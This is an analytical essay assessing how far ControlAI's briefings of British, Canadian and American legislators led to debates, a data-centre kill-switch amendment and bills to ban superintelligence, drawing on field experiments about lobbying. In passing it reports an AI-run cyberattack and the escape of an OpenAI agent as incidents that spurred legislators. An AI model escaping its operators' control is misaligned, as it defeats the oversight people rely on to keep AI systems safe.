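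lgonza rates the difficulty of ControlAI's request as "high", the same as Zero Hour's, but others could disagree because Zero Hour's supporters back the text of a particular bill and ControlAI's statement doesn't mention one. The September 2026 letter from more than 70 MPs and peers in support of Alex Sobel's bill is a closer match for Zero Hour's list. It came 21 months after ControlAI began its outreach, and had half as many names as Zero Hour had after one year. Some supporters of the bill may not have signed the letter, so the true gap could be smaller. Sobel had also sponsored an earlier version of Zero Hour's bill (UK Parliament's *Climate and Nature Bill* (2024)).

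### Starting without contacts

lgonza's reply to comparisons like these is that ControlAI had a much worse starting position. The study lists six advantages that a campaign might have at its launch, including founders with political connections, existing relationships, favourable public opinion, celebrity supporters and an established organisation. Every other campaign had at least one of them, and lgonza finds that ControlAI had none.

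Before the People's Pledge launched, a YouGov poll had found 61 percent support for the referendum it sought, and Boris Johnson, then Mayor of London, signed within ten days of the launch. In October 2011, 81 Conservative MPs defied their party's instructions to vote for a referendum. Many of the 87 MPs who signed the pledge must have wanted one already, so the campaign mostly recorded existing support. ControlAI started with hardly any such support, since the only sitting legislator lgonza could find who had previously signed a statement on extinction risk from AI was Ted Lieu, a member of the US Congress. A ControlAI signature is therefore more likely to reflect a change of mind, which makes it stronger evidence of influence than a signature for the People's Pledge or the Big Ask.

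It doesn't show how large the allowance should be, though. Unfamiliar issues also have advantages, which lgonza leaves out by counting novelty only as a handicap. Few MPs had taken a position on superintelligence that they would have to reverse, and the parties had no settled line for them to break. ControlAI's staff also open their briefings with the 2023 expert statement, an asset that isn't among the six.

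lgonza admits that nobody knows how many of the signatories would have reached similar views anyway, but still thinks ControlAI was clearly the main cause, because legislators had spoken out about extinction in such numbers only in Britain. That is reasonable but not conclusive. Britain had also hosted the 2023 summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, so its legislators may have been readier than most to take the subject seriously.

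lgonza also lists as a limitation that the study can't separate ControlAI's method from its execution. ControlAI knows the subject well, has an office in London and has refined its message over several campaigns. Another group using the same plan might do worse, or better if it had stronger political connections. lgonza nonetheless concludes that direct briefing is an efficient way to recruit legislators, which is a lot to infer from one campaign. Results UK also relies on professional staff dealing directly with parliamentarians, and lgonza describes it as "structurally the most similar to ControlAI", but it comes last in the table.

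### How the Big Ask became law

lgonza credits two of the eight with major results. The Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, and the People's Pledge contributed to the Brexit referendum. As lgonza points out, both had support from the wider public as well as from MPs.

The Big Ask built public support first. Friends of the Earth asked people to send their MP a postcard, and Carter and Childs report that about 200 postcards seemed to be enough to get an MP to sign the motion. Local groups then tried to get a large batch to as many MPs as possible. By the autumn of 2006, constituents had personally lobbied 620 of the 646 MPs. Friends of the Earth says that nearly 200,000 people contacted their MP over the whole campaign. ControlAI's subscribers needed 1,000 to 2,000 emails per signature, perhaps because emails are easier to ignore than postcards or because nobody concentrated them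 on particular MPs.

By 1 September 2006, 380 MPs had signed, or 59 percent of the Commons, but the government still had not agreed to a bill. That day David Cameron, the new Conservative leader, who wanted to change his party's image, called for one alongside the director of Friends of the Earth, as did the Liberal Democrats' environment spokesman. David Miliband, the environment secretary, said privately, "We cannot be seen to be the only party not supporting this idea", and within six weeks he promised legislation. The Act eventually passed by 463 votes to 3. Carter and Childs think the campaign played a critical role, but they also credit stronger science, media coverage, pressure from business and the Stern report on the economic costs of climate change.

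Zero Hour was less successful. When its bill was debated in January 2025, more than 190 MPs supported it, including 80 from the governing Labour Party, but Labour's whips told their MPs to vote against it. According to a parliamentary motion signed by 106 MPs, the debate ended unfinished and the bill did not progress. Zero Hour had the support of about four times as many MPs as ControlAI has, and its issue was easier.

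lgonza chose well-known, successful campaigns, which makes the recruitment test harder for ControlAI, because the average campaign presumably recruits fewer legislators. But this choice also hides how often campaigns fail after recruiting their supporters. Before the Big Ask, Friends of the Earth had used much the same approach on home energy conservation, road traffic and cold homes, with much less success. Its sister groups then tried to repeat the Big Ask in seven European countries. In Hungary, the campaign had the support of more than 400 civil society groups and a parliamentary committee, but the government withdrew the bill just before the 2010 election. None of these attempts is among the study's eight campaigns, so the study can't be used to estimate how likely a campaign with 125 signatories is to change the law.

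### From recruitment speed to cost-effectiveness

lgonza says plainly that signatures are not policy impact and that recruitment speed is only one dimension of effectiveness. Several steps are therefore missing between the study's evidence and its conclusion that funding ControlAI is among the most cost-effective options.

The study measures staff, not spending, and has no data on marginal returns. It also doesn't estimate the chance that signatures lead to a law, how far a law would reduce the risk, or the harm a campaign might do. Among the comparators, recruiting efficiently and changing the law don't go together. On lgonza's figures, The Big Ask won fewer supporters per FTE than Zero Hour, but it got its law and Zero Hour did not.

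The study also compares ControlAI with the wrong alternatives, such as the Conservative Environment Network. A donor who wants to reduce the risk from AI could realistically fund safety research or other groups that lobby on AI instead, and the study includes none of these. Even if ControlAI had recruited legislators much faster than every other British campaign, that would not show that a pound spent on it reduces the risk more than a pound spent on research.

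lgonza presented the study as the first of a series. Later posts were to cover public awareness, briefings for journalists, grassroots groups, and volunteers who use ControlAI's method after training by Torchbearer Community. The last of these would help to separate the method from the people now using it. No further instalment seems to have appeared, and lgonza's post had drawn no comments on the forum by August 2026.

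## Tracing what became of the outreach: debates, amendments and bills

A signature lowers the risk only if it leads someone to do something that makes a law more likely. We can't tell from counts whether that happened. The alternative is to follow particular debates and bills from beginning to end and ask what caused each step.

### How a case history supports a causal claim

Political scientists call this method process tracing. The investigator first lists the steps that should have occurred if the outreach mattered. Here, legislators would meet the campaign, start talking about superintelligence, use the campaign's arguments or wording, propose a text, win over colleagues, and get a response from the government. The investigator then looks for evidence of each step and considers what else could have produced it. The order of events also matters, because a warning published after a legislator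 called for a debate can't have prompted that call.

A trace is stronger evidence of a campaign's influence if it would have been unlikely without the campaign. Suppose a peer whose speech ControlAI had prompted would thank the organisation half the time, and a peer who would have spoken anyway would thank it one time in ten. Thanks are then five times as likely if ControlAI prompted the speech, so an investigator who began at even odds should move to five to one, or an 83 percent chance that it did. A speech without thanks would lower the chance only from 50 to 36 percent, since many people who get help don't mention it.

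The one in ten is the hard number to estimate. Some peers who have cared about AI for decades would accept help with a speech and then politely acknowledge it. If they would do so half the time, their thanks are no evidence that ControlAI prompted the speech.

### The House of Lords debates of January 2026

The Lords held two short debates on superintelligence in January 2026, and both show signs of ControlAI's outreach. Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened the first on 8 January. He said he was grateful for ControlAI's support "in preparing this speech", according to the official record republished in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). He asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain, and champion an international prohibition, which closely matches ControlAI's programme. Baroness Ritchie credited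 briefings by ControlAI's advisers for her understanding that nobody has a technical solution. Baroness Foster didn't mention the organisation, but she told peers that modern AI systems are "grown" rather than built piece by piece, which is close to how ControlAI's staff explain it in their briefings.

Fairfax might well have spoken without any help. He told the House that he had been interested in the subject all his life, had first raised it there in his twenties, and had spoken on it again two years earlier, before ControlAI's British campaign began. In his question he quoted a recent warning about autonomous AI from the head of MI5, the domestic security service, and four other speakers also mentioned MI5. ControlAI probably influenced what Fairfax asked for more than his decision to ask.

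The other peers drew on many sources. Of the twelve who spoke before the minister replied, six quoted AI scientists or company executives and two thanked ControlAI. Baroness Browning used a briefing from the Institution of Engineering and Technology, and Lord Clement-Jones said he had signed the AI Red Lines initiative, a separate international appeal. Baroness Bennett doubted that current methods would lead to human-level AI and talked mostly about power cuts and undersea cables.

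Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, opened the second debate on 29 January by asking about plans for an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He thanked ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026). Foster thanked ControlAI this time and noted that it was the second such debate within a month. Hunt's case is better evidence of influence than Fairfax's because his speech mentions no long-standing interest. He quoted an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but it was published that same week, probably too late to have prompted the debate. Hunt also pursued the subject outside the debate. He had put an oral question to ministers three days earlier, and Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026) shows him raising superintelligence again in March.

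Not every speaker in the debate supported ControlAI's position. Among the first six, Hunt, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford wanted a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought it desirable but impossible in the short term, because the United States would not co-operate under President Trump. Lord Tarassenko, after talking to colleagues at the government's AI Security Institute, thought it unenforceable. Lord Stevenson asked the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress the technology.

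Tarassenko preferred a milder idea from Baroness Harding, a commission on the ethics of superintelligence. Her model was the Warnock committee, which worked out rules for embryo research in the 1980s before the science had caught up. Clement-Jones said that a Lords committee on AI had recommended the same approach eight years earlier. So some of the ideas in these debates were much older than the campaign. In a debate that ControlAI helped to bring about, peers also heard proposals that competed with its own.

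Ministers conceded little. In a December 2025 answer, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote that the possibility of superintelligence "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). At the first January debate, Lord Leong replied for the government that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point of use, and that a single AI bill would be very difficult. At the second, the minister argued that Britain would best protect itself by leading in developing and deploying AI (Hersey, *UK govt counters AI superintelligence moratorium call with strategic safety push*, 2026).

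### The kill-switch amendment

The chain of evidence is longer for Alex Sobel. In December 2025 he published *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (Sobel, 2025). The following spring he proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal as joint work with him, and he argued for it in ControlAI's newsletter. Eleven MPs co-sponsored the amendment: seven Labour, two Conservative, one Plaid Cymru and one independent.

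UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would have allowed, but not required, ministers to create "last-resort powers" to shut down data centres or the AI systems they run. Ministers could have used these powers only if an important computer network had been compromised, an AI system had caused or contributed to the problem, and the result posed a catastrophic risk. Data centres would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. ControlAI suggested that the amendment could contain the first definition of superintelligence in law, but the term appears only in a list of dangers that ministers would have had to cover in reports every six months.

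NC12 never came to a vote in the Commons. MPs debated it on 16 June as part of a large group of amendments, reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). According to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, they voted on only three of these. They then passed the bill without NC12.

Hansard (2026), the official record, indicates how hard it would have been to win a vote. The most successful of the three amendments, on sharing information with countries that can't guarantee a fair trial, lost by 162 votes to 246, so at least 43 opponents would have had to switch sides for it to pass. Sobel and five of his seven Labour co-sponsors voted with the government on both of the other amendments, which concerned foreign technology and foreign powers. Neither vote was about shutting down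 AI, but it seems these MPs could sponsor NC12 without opposing the government on the bill more generally.

The text then moved to the House of Lords, where Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron had proposed a nearly identical clause by 21 August (UK Parliament, *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee*, 2026). Sobel's version had covered only data centre operators. Theirs also put duties on AI companies and added prison sentences of up to two years. The bill was still in Grand Committee in early September. Grand Committees don't vote, and a single objection blocks an amendment, so the peers would have had to bring the clause back at a later stage to force a decision. It is unclear whether they did.

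The near-identical wording is strong evidence that NC12 led to the Lords clause, but it doesn't show that ControlAI created the two peers' interest in AI. Clement-Jones had chaired the Lords committee on AI years before, and Kidron had proposed another clause to the same bill, requiring the AI Security Institute to approve some AI products before their release in Britain. In her explanatory note, she credits the Global Call for AI Red Lines and the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. If the government eventually accepts some version of either clause, several organisations could reasonably claim credit.

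### Sobel's bill and the government's refusal

The evidence is clearest for the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted and Sobel introduced on 8 September. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* opens by proposing to prohibit "the development, deployment, and operation" of superintelligent systems, and Stan quotes the same words from the bill before Parliament. An MP worried by the news might have introduced some AI bill without ControlAI's help. Lord Holmes had already introduced one in March 2025, although Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill* (2025) records no progress since its first day. But a detailed ban in ControlAI's wording is very unlikely to have reached the Commons without ControlAI.

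The letter supporting the bill followed three days later, and ControlAI published that too. Its signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They asked the Prime Minister to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to build a coalition for an international agreement. Among the signatories, Foster had spoken in both January debates, Lord Goldsmith had spoken in the first, and John McDonnell had co-sponsored NC12. The support of at least these three lasted for months and took several forms, as one would expect if it was sincere.

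The government said the bill was not the right approach. Government opposition normally stops a backbencher's bill, because the Commons gives such bills little time. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP make a short speech in favour of a new law. The Commons usually allows the bill to be introduced, but it then needs a second reading, the first debate on its principles. In a normal session, MPs set aside only thirteen Fridays for backbenchers' bills, and those that win a place in an annual ballot go first.

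When time runs out on a Friday afternoon, the clerk reads out the titles of the remaining bills, and any MP can stop one by shouting "Object". Government whips usually make sure someone does. On 4 July 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Friday 4th July 2025* (2025), MPs stopped bills on ticket sales, peat and abusive lawsuits this way. A bill that does get a debate can still run out of time if its opponents keep talking. At least 100 MPs must vote to end the debate, which is more than twice the number who had signed ControlAI's statement by May.

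Sobel's bill was due for its second reading on 13 November. It is unclear what happened to it that day, but without the government's support, a single objection would have been enough to stop it.

Sobel and ControlAI must have known these odds, but MPs often propose such bills to raise awareness, as MLex's *UK proposed law to ban superintelligent AI published by campaign group* (2026) notes. One sign that the bill may have done more is that the government left open narrower measures against national security risks on the day Sobel introduced it, according to Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The demand for a ban may have made something like NC12 look moderate. But ministers could have been considering such measures anyway, since MI5 had raised the danger and the cyber bill was already in Parliament. Internal government documents could show which came first,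 but nobody has published any.

### What else was pushing legislators

The table gives a judgement of how likely each British event would have been without ControlAI.

| Event | Trace of ControlAI | Main rival causes | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairfax's debate, 8 January | Thanks; similar requests | MI5's warning; his lifelong interest | Probably, with milder requests |
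| Hunt's debate, 29 January | Thanks | Warnings from the AI Security Institute and company heads | Perhaps |
| NC12 | Joint work with Sobel | Cyberattacks; the cyber bill gave MPs an opportunity | Unlikely in this form |
| Sobel's bill | ControlAI wrote it | AI incidents that summer | Very unlikely |
| Letter to the Prime Minister | ControlAI published it | AI incidents that summer | Unlikely |
| Interest in "targeted action" | None that is public | Advice from security officials | Probably |

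ControlAI seems to have had the most influence on the texts that legislators put forward and the least on the government's decisions. This matters for ΔP, the change in the probability that a law passes, because the British government largely controls which bills pass.

AI incidents, rather than the outreach, may have prompted some of this activity, but only what came after them. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a large cyberattack run mostly by AI. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 10th December 2025* (2025) records an MP citing it in a Commons debate the following month, and Clement-Jones referred to it on 8 January. The attack could have contributed to everything that followed. The escape of OpenAI's agent became public only in July 2026, so it may have brought in signatories for the September letter but could not have influenced the January debates or NC12.

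Scientists' warnings are harder to separate from the campaign because ControlAI uses them in its briefings. The best-known warning, the 2023 statement on extinction risk, had been public for more than a year before ControlAI contacted its first British legislator. Yet most of the parliamentarians ControlAI met early on knew little about AI. So the statement had not been enough by itself, and explaining it in person may have been ControlAI's contribution. But ControlAI probably couldn't have persuaded many of them without the scientists. Both causes may have been necessary, in which case the result can't be divided into a share for each.

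The campaign was partly responsible for the press coverage. Sobel promoted NC12 in the Telegraph, and the Guardian was first to report the letter. Public opinion matters less to unelected peers, but it may explain why some MPs thought signing was safe.

### Two organisations and one Parliament in Canada

AI Governance and Safety Canada (AIGS) launched in 2022, began publishing policy papers in 2023, and testified on a proposed AI law, all before ControlAI had anyone in Canada. AIGS says the government adopted the top recommendation from both its 2023 and 2024 papers. It nearly went bankrupt in September 2025. Its total revenue that year was about C$80,000, less than half the £100,000 assumed earlier for one year of a ControlAI employee's work.

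The following autumn and winter were its most successful. A part-time co-ordinator sent MPs hundreds of emails, which led to dozens of meetings and then to six invitations to testify before parliamentary committees. An underpaid director and many volunteers kept the cost down. During those months, Buteau was also briefing members of the same Parliament for ControlAI, and Canada's AI minister had just called a 30-day consultation on a national strategy, which gave politicians a reason to look for witnesses. A committee member who heard from both groups may not know which one persuaded them.

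Dividing the credit for a hearing on superintelligence among those who lobbied for it requires a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of such a hearing depends on who lobbies for it.

| Who lobbies | Chance of a hearing |
|---|---|
| Neither group | 10% |
| AIGS only | 40% |
| ControlAI only | 30% |
| Both | 70% |

With both groups at work, losing ControlAI would lower the chance by 30 percentage points and losing AIGS would lower it by 40. These add up to 70, but together the groups raised the chance by only 60. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, removes the double counting by averaging what each group adds over every order in which they could have arrived. ControlAI adds 20 points if it arrives first and 30 if it arrives second, so its share is 25. AIGS adds 30 if first and 40 if second, so its share is 35, and the two shares add up to 60.

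This is a fair way to divide credit for the past, but a donor deciding whether to fund ControlAI next year should use a different figure. ControlAI is worth 30 points if AIGS will keep operating regardless, and 20 if AIGS is about to close. AIGS came very close to closing in 2025, so a donor would have needed to know about its finances to value ControlAI's work correctly.

### The American ban

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House). It proposes much the same thing as Sobel's bill, but there is much less public evidence linking it to ControlAI. ControlAI had met members of Congress and many of their staff, but it is not known to have written this bill, whereas it wrote the British one.

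The bill's visible supporters came from inside the industry. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports endorsements from employees of several AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Some industry leaders were also asking Congress for guardrails, though not for this ban. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that on the day of the announcement, technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. Any of these pressures could have encouraged the sponsors, as could private conversations with advocates that nobody has publicly described.

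The American bill appeared only 15 days after Sobel's British one. That is probably too little time for Sobel's to have inspired a bill that would set up a whole federal department. More likely, the two had common causes, such as that summer's incidents and warnings, or campaigners in contact with both sets of legislators. Like Sobel's, the American bill has little chance of passing soon, because Republicans control Congress and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

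### Was ControlAI the main cause in Britain?

lgonza's argument that it was, based on the lack of comparable statements by legislators elsewhere, would be convincing if the countries had been alike in every other way and if the statements had been a neutral measure of legislators' concern. Neither was true.

The statements are a poor measure of legislators' concern because ControlAI asked for them, so the number of names partly reflects where it was collecting signatures. A French or Australian legislator who was just as worried had no ControlAI statement to sign and no adviser asking them to sign one. It would be fairer to compare speeches, written questions and bills, which legislators anywhere can produce without an invitation. By that measure Britain is no longer alone, since two members of the US Congress have introduced a ban of their own.

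Britain was also unusual before the campaign started. It had hosted the Bletchley summit and set up the AI Security Institute, and its governing party had promised binding regulation in its manifesto, so speakers could press ministers to keep that promise. In the House of Lords, unelected members with expertise could spend time on an issue that wouldn't win votes.

Canada provides a better test, because ControlAI used the same method there later. More than 40 parliamentarians supported its statement within about a year and a half of its arrival. AIGS had worked in Canada since 2022 without publishing a similar list, though it had much less money and focused on policy papers and testimony. This is good evidence that ControlAI's method produces public supporters, but weaker evidence that it makes legislators more concerned in general, since Canadian legislators were also following the news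 about AI.

The British and Canadian evidence supports a narrower claim than lgonza's. ControlAI was very probably the main reason that an organised group of British parliamentarians asked for a ban in 2026, but it was one of several reasons that Parliament was discussing the danger at all.

### A law that passed

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, is the first example here of what advocates contribute to a law that takes effect. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In California, a bill's "sponsors" are outside organisations that propose it or help to write it, and the legislature names them in its analyses. SB 53's sponsors were Encode AI, Economic Security Action California and the Secure AI Project.

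Some of the credit for SB 53 belongs to earlier efforts. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had first introduced a stronger one, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and asked a group of academics for advice. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protections, and Wiener expanded SB 53 along those lines. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 shortly before it passed.

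The Center for AI Safety Action Fund did not sponsor SB 53, but its failed bill, SB 1047, led to the report that shaped SB 53. Anyone who evaluated the fund's work only up to the veto of SB 1047 would have valued it at nothing. For the same reason, it is too early to dismiss Sobel's bill, though it had only been introduced, while SB 1047 had passed both houses of its legislature before the veto.

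The Californian proposal also had to be scaled back to become law. Several of the largest developers had already promised to publish safety plans of this kind, and fines are capped at $1 million per violation. In the formula's terms, the advocates appear to have achieved a substantial ΔP for a law with a small R (the fall in risk if the law is adopted). ControlAI is seeking a much larger R with its British bill, but there is little sign so far that ΔP is much above zero.

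## Experiments that randomly assign legislators to be lobbied

Nobody can know what Alex Sobel or Lord Hunt would have done if ControlAI had never contacted them. A field experiment can answer that question for a group of legislators, though not for any one of them. The researcher randomly chooses which legislators on a list a lobbyist will contact, and the rest form the control group. If the list is long enough, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including things nobody has measured, such as how much they already worried about AI. They also see the same news. The control group's behaviour is therefore a good estimate of what the contacted legislators would have done without the lobbying.

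ControlAI's records don't allow this comparison, because legislators chose whether to accept a briefing. If we compared those who accepted with those who declined, we would mistake an existing difference in interest for an effect of the briefings. Experimenters avoid this mistake by comparing all the legislators they assigned to a meeting with all those they didn't, even if some of the meetings never took place.

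Chance alone will still produce some difference between the groups. The standard error measures how large that difference typically is. In about 95 percent of experiments, the true effect lies within two standard errors of the estimate.

### Messages from voters

The largest reported effect on votes comes from one of the smallest interventions, a campaign that sent New Hampshire legislators about three emails each in favour of a bill. The communication researcher Daniel Bergan tested the campaign in a 2009 study. According to *Writing your representatives*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the emails raised the share voting for the bill by 20 percentage points. Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people, so three emails may be more than most usually get on one subject.

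In a later experiment, in Michigan in 2011, a consulting firm phoned voters, read them a short description of an anti-bullying bill, and connected those who agreed to their legislator's office (Bergan 2015, *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote*). Bergan and a colleague, Rick Cole, randomly assigned legislators to receive 22, 33, 65 or no calls. Legislators assigned any calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill than those assigned none, a statistically significant difference.

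Sixty-five calls to a legislator had no more effect than 22. If the same is true for AI, a campaign should spread its supporters' messages over many legislators instead of concentrating them on a few. Friends of the Earth concluded the opposite during its Big Ask campaign, when it took about 200 postcards to win over an MP, but it had no control group.

Showing legislators polls of their constituents can also change how they vote. In 2008, researchers asked 10,690 people in New Mexico about the governor's spending proposals and sent a random half of the legislature the results for their own districts. Those legislators were much more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wanted. ControlAI shows legislators polls too, and this evidence suggests that doing so should help where voters in the district agree with ControlAI, but that an unbiased local poll would push the legislator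 the other way where they disagree.

*Writing your representatives* uses Bergan's two experiments to estimate that changing the outcome of a vote would cost about $3.1 million in California and $58 million in Congress, counting volunteers' time as money. It suggests that a federal version of SB 53 would probably be worth that. But both experiments measured votes on bills that had reached a vote. Bills like Sobel's, or the American ban, may never get that far, in which case legislators' support for them wouldn't change the outcome. The figure for Congress also depends on scaling up from two state bills by population and then doubling the result, because members of Congress hear from more people.

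### Donors and dinners

In 2013 CREDO Action, a liberal American group, asked the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives for meetings about a bill to ban a chemical. The prospective attendees were all local members of the group who had donated to political campaigns. CREDO described them as "local campaign donors" to a random third of the offices and only as constituents to the rest.

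Of the 64 offices that knew about the donations, 8 (12.5 percent) offered a meeting with the representative or the chief of staff, compared with 3 of the 127 other offices (2.4 percent). A gap this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. About half the offices in each group offered some kind of meeting, so knowing about the donations led offices to offer more senior meetings but not more meetings overall. The experiment couldn't show whether senior meetings changed anyone's position, because only nine representatives went on to cosponsor the bill. ControlAI has mostly met staff in the United States, so donors might help it meet more members of Congress.

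The setting of a meeting may also matter. Good Authority's *When lobbyists and legislators socialize, lobbyists are more likely to get what they want* describes an experiment by the political scientist Christian Grose and three co-authors in the California legislature. A lobbying firm invited a random third of legislators to meet at a restaurant, asked another third to meet at their Capitol offices, and did not contact the rest. In both kinds of meeting, the lobbyist asked the legislator to post support for the same state policy on social media. Legislators in the restaurant group were over 25 percentage points more likely to do so than those in either of the other groups.

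The size of that effect is uncertain. California has 120 legislators, so each group had about 40 members. If 10 percent of the control group posted, the margin of error on a 25-point effect would be about 17 points either way. Another account of the experiment puts the effect at 12 points. For ControlAI, the more important result may be that office meetings did no better than no meeting, because its briefings are much more like office meetings than dinners.

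### Null results from two state legislatures

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four experiments with three lobbyists who already had good relationships with the legislators. One was a disabled veteran who campaigned on veterans' issues, one worked for a private college, and one was president of a trade association of colleges.

The experiment with the veteran is the closest to what ControlAI does, because he briefed legislators face to face. It covered 81 members of a Southern state's lower house and 16 bills to help veterans. The researchers assigned 24 legislators to the veteran, 29 to a staffer from the legislature's own Veterans' Caucus, and the other 28 to neither. Each legislator in the first two groups was due to be lobbied on four of the bills, chosen at random. The veteran met 22 of his 24. The researchers then counted how often legislators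 cosponsored the bills.

The other experiments took place in a Northern state and used written messages about higher education funding. In both 2016 and 2017, the college's lobbyist asked roughly 200 legislators to tweet their support for two spending programmes, and sent each legislator a one-page research report on only one of the two. In 2018, the trade association's president emailed 96 legislators and did not email another 100.

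| Who lobbied | Outcome | Control | Lobbied | Estimated effect (points) | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veteran, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 13.5% | −1.2 | −5.3 to 2.9 |
| College lobbyist, 2016 | Tweet | 2.9% | 1.4% | −1.4 | −4.1 to 1.3 |
| College lobbyist, 2017 | Tweet | 3.4% | 2.4% | −0.9 | −4.2 to 2.4 |
| Trade association president | Tweet | 0% | 0% | 0 | about −4 to 4 |
| Caucus staffer, in person | Cosponsorship | 16.3% | 26.7% | 4.0 | −2.1 to 10.1 |

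None of the lobbyists had a detectable effect, and the ranges rule out a benefit of more than about four points. The staffer gave the same information and was much more effective, so Camp and colleagues conclude that policy information can influence legislators, but that legislators are cautious when it comes from a lobbyist.

This experiment alone can't show that legislators trust staffers more than lobbyists. By chance, the staffer's briefings covered two already popular bills unusually often. After the researchers adjusted for which bills he had covered, his lead over the control group fell from ten points to four, which could also be due to chance. The gap between him and the veteran is then about five points, with a standard error of nearly four.

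Better evidence that the staffer could persuade legislators comes from the year before, when similar briefings in the same legislature raised cosponsorship by about five percentage points from a base of nearly 10 percent. In the Niskanen Center interview *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, Adam Zelizer says he met with about 75 legislators there himself, on behalf of a caucus, so the staffer who succeeded seems to have been one of the researchers. His role doesn't undermine the comparison, because he couldn't choose which bills to discuss with whom, but someone else might have been less persuasive.

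### Emails about AI policy

Schiff and Schiff (2023) ran a much larger experiment on AI policy, described in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*. In late 2021, working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, covering nearly every state legislator in the United States. Each email invited the legislator to a webinar on AI policy that December. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

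The experiment had six versions of the email, made up of three approaches in two forms each. One form stressed economic and technological competition, and the other stressed ethics and social harm. The control emails described the think tank and linked to its website, the second approach gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the third told a story. The competition story was about growing competition between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of a facial recognition error.

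Schiff and Schiff counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the links, or registered for or attended the webinar. Compared with the control message, expert information raised engagement by 28 percent and stories raised it by 34 percent. Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective. Ethics attracted as much interest as competition, regardless of the legislator's party. They say in *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024) that this surprised them, because much of the policy debate had treated AI as a tool of innovation.

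These are relative increases, which can make an effect sound larger than it is. If 5 percent of offices responded to the control message, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 6.7 percent, or one more office responding for every 59 emails. If 20 percent responded, the same increase would mean one more for every 15 emails.

The control offices also received an email, so the experiment compares kinds of message and can't show the effect of contacting legislators compared with not contacting them. Some of the difference may have come from the links, since a story or a fact sheet is more tempting to open than an organisation's home page. A click is also weak evidence of a legislator's political position, because it committed the legislator to nothing and in many offices a member of staff will have made it.

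For ControlAI, the experiment is most useful as evidence about getting meetings. Only about one in eleven MPs had accepted a briefing by February 2026, so improving the invitation could help more than improving the briefing. Schiff and Schiff's results suggest that a story would attract just as much attention in an email as the expert statement that opens ControlAI's briefings, though attracting attention isn't the same as persuading someone in a meeting. Brennen (2025), in *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers' attention*, reports a similar finding from researchers at Penn State. Other approaches may work only on some legislators. Purtle and colleagues (2022), in *Local economic data encourages legislators to open emails*, found that such data helped only with Democrats.

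ControlAI could test which emails lead to more meetings at almost no cost. It already sends cold emails to whole legislatures, so it could write two versions, choose at random which legislators get each, and count the meetings that follow. The campaign needs meetings, so counting them would be more useful than counting clicks.

Legislators engaged much more in states whose legislatures had more staff and longer sessions, which is encouraging for a campaign in a full-time parliament. Legislators in states that had not yet passed any AI laws also engaged more. If that was because AI was new to them, interest in this kind of email will have fallen since 2021 as AI became familiar. Party may also matter more now. Schiff, in *How new issues become polarized*, describes early American AI policymaking as apparently bipartisan and uses a survey of 129 state legislators to study whether that will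 last.

### Why the results differ

The results differ partly because the experiments measured different acts. Opening a link is easy, and a third more offices did it when the email was interesting. Tweeting in support of a budget item is also easy, but hardly any legislators in the Northern state would do it for a lobbyist. The entire result of the 2016 experiment consists of three tweets about programmes that legislators had a report on and six about programmes they didn't. But Bergan found large effects on votes, which matter much more than tweets, so the difficulty of the act can't fully explain the differences.

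Who contacts a legislator probably matters more. Unlike a lobbyist for a college, voters can remove a legislator from office. Camp and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which a call from an interest group's staff did not make state legislators more likely to support its bill, but there was some evidence that calls from constituents did. If this pattern is general, emails from ControlAI's supporters could be more persuasive per hour of staff time than its briefings, though probably not in the House of Lords, whose members are not elected.

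The effect of lobbying should also depend on salience, meaning how much attention an issue already gets. Bergan expects smaller effects on well-publicised and polarising issues, and says the Michigan bill was neither. But the veteran had no effect, even though his bills were popular too and nobody else outside the legislature was lobbying for them. So low salience isn't enough to make cheap lobbying work, though it may be necessary.

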